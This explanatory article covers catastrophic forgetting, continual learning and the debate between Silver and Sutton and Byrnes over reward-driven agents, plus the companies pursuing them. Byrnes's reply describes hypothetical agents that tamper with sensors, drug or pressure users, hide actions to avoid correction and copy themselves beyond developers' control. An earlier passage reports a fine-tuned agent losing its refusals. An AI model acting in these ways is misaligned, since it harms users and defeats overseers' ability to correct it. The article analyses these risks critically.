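Forgetting is one reason companies still freeze their models' weights. When a neural network learns something new, the changes can overwrite what it learned earlier, sometimes so suddenly and completely that researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in small networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer it still affects large language models.

Training a program on a new problem can make it fail an old one. Consider a program that multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it correctly answers 2 to an old problem with inputs of 1 and 1. A new problem has inputs of 1 and 0, and the right answer is 3. Training on the new problem raises the first weight to 3 but leaves the second at 1, because the second has no effect on the answer. The program now gets the new problem right but answers 4 to the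 old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both, but training on the new problem alone would not produce them.

IBM's article sorts the remedies into three kinds:

- The system can practise old examples alongside new ones, which would have led the small program to the right weights.
- It can slow down changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills, as DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed in 2017.
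- It can add new capacity for new skills and leave the old part alone.

Google has also built a prototype called Hope, in which some parts learn quickly and others change slowly or hardly at all. It did better than a standard design on several language tests, but Goodhart says it doesn't solve the problem of forgetting.

Forgetting affects safety because models also learn to refuse harmful requests, and they can lose that behaviour. Shao and colleagues studied an agent that practised using a computer by concentrating on its recent failures. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided fake websites set up to steal information, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. A remedy for forgetting could therefore protect good behaviour as well as skills, if developers set out to preserve both.

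### The case for letting machines learn

A machine that can't learn has its own dangers, because the world changes around it. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, examined five years of data from the engineering company Bosch, which uses predictions to decide when its machines need maintenance. Bosch introduced new products while still making the old ones, 25 configurations in all, and its machines produced so much data that it couldn't keep everything and retrain from scratch. Continual learning methods predicted better than the alternatives and reduced measures of cost by more than 40 per cent.

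Maintenance suits continual learning unusually well because the system predicts one kind of event, and the factory soon finds out whether a machine has broken down. A system that gives medical or political advice would be harder to judge, since a mistake may take years to show. But freezing the Bosch model for safety could also cause harm, because its predictions would get worse as new products arrived, and a missed fault can hurt somebody.

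#### The Era of Experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI is running out of useful human text and that imitating people won't take it far beyond human ability. They want agents that learn over months or years from the results of their actions. As an early example they cite AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a system that checks proofs.

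The rewards in their plan come from the agent's surroundings. A health agent might receive a reward based on its user's heart rate, sleep and exercise, and a language tutor one based on exam results. The user would also say how satisfied he was, and a second learning process would use his answers to change how the reward combines its signals.

Here is how this might work for a man who wants to be fitter. The reward is

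reward = a × thousands of steps a day + b × hours of sleep

With a and b both at 1, a plan with 20,000 steps and five hours of sleep scores 25, while one with 10,000 steps and eight hours scores 18. The agent pushes the first plan. The man complains that he is exhausted, and the second process changes a to 0.5 and b to 3. The first plan still scores 25, but the second now scores 29, so the agent switches to it.

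Silver and Sutton think continued learning could correct even a badly chosen goal before it does great harm. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips would notice people's concern and change course long before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that an agent that learns by acting in the physical world can't improve overnight, because real-world tests such as drug trials take time. They admit that such agents would leave people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to interpret, and that perfect correction is not guaranteed.

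Samuel and Wiener would both recognise this proposal, in which people supply the purpose and keep revising it, as Wiener's expert translator does when she corrects the machine's work. But Wiener had limited his conclusion to machines that people can't interrupt in time, and the plan works only if the complaints arrive early enough to limit the damage.

#### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who had written about manipulative predictions, answered within weeks in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience, but he thinks the plan for controlling it will fail because the agent can score better by interfering with the signals than by helping the user.

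The fitness agent shows what he means. Byrnes imagines it taking the man's step counter and fixing it to a paint shaker. If the counter then registers 60,000 steps a day and the man sleeps eight hours, the reward under the corrected weights is

0.5 × 60 + 3 × 8 = 54

This beats both honest plans. Reducing a to zero would end the agent's interest in step counts, but it could then drug the man to make him sleep. If his satisfaction counts too, the agent could pressure him into reporting that he is happy. Byrnes argues that the second process only chooses among rewards that are all dangerous when a capable enough agent pursues them.

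Silver and Sutton could reply that the man would notice the paint shaker, and that his developers would then fix the reward. Developers already train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change something and try again. Byrnes calls this a great approach for today, but he expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction, just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. Such an agent would hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it.

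He adds that correction may come too late even without deception. An agent of this type usually judges a plan by its learned estimate of the reward. It receives the actual reward only after it has acted, and then the estimate improves. If the agent has already copied itself to a computer outside its developers' control, improving the estimate doesn't remove the copy.

The disagreement is about when an agent becomes able to anticipate correction, and whether people will have found a safe reward by then. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists but that nobody has one. He concedes that kindness in present language models is some evidence of real good behaviour, because they take their habits from human writing. His warning is about agents that learn mostly by reward.

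Byrnes was probably too optimistic about the near term. In the discussion under his essay, he called one OpenAI model's dishonesty a minor training problem that companies would fix very soon without new ideas. The attack on Hugging Face fifteen months later suggests that trial and error was working less well than he thought, even with agents that fall far short of the ones he fears.

### The companies building such machines

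Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. He wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* reports that he told Wired that human data is like a fossil fuel, while self-teaching systems are like a renewable source and can go on learning without limit.

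Investors have taken Silver seriously. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first round of investment ever in Europe. In June it chose Google's cloud service to train what it calls "superlearners", according to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026). By September it had hired six senior people as cofounders, four of whom had worked with Silver at DeepMind.

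Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has also said that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle to general intelligence. He was agreeing with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who doubted that anyone would overcome this obstacle within a few years. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models before leaving to found Core Automation, considers continual learning one of the last missing pieces.

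Anthropic's researchers have been more confident. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Both work for a company that would profit from a solution, though most of the people who call the problem hard also work for such companies.

Silver has said that making such systems safe will take an enormous amount of research and that he does not claim to have the answers. His plans may also weaken a safeguard he and Sutton described, which is that the slowness of the physical world limits how fast an agent can learn. Ineffable's agents are meant to learn partly inside world models, simulations that predict the results of actions. An agent can run through a simulated year in far less than a year, so the physical world would slow it down only when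 it had to check the simulation against reality.
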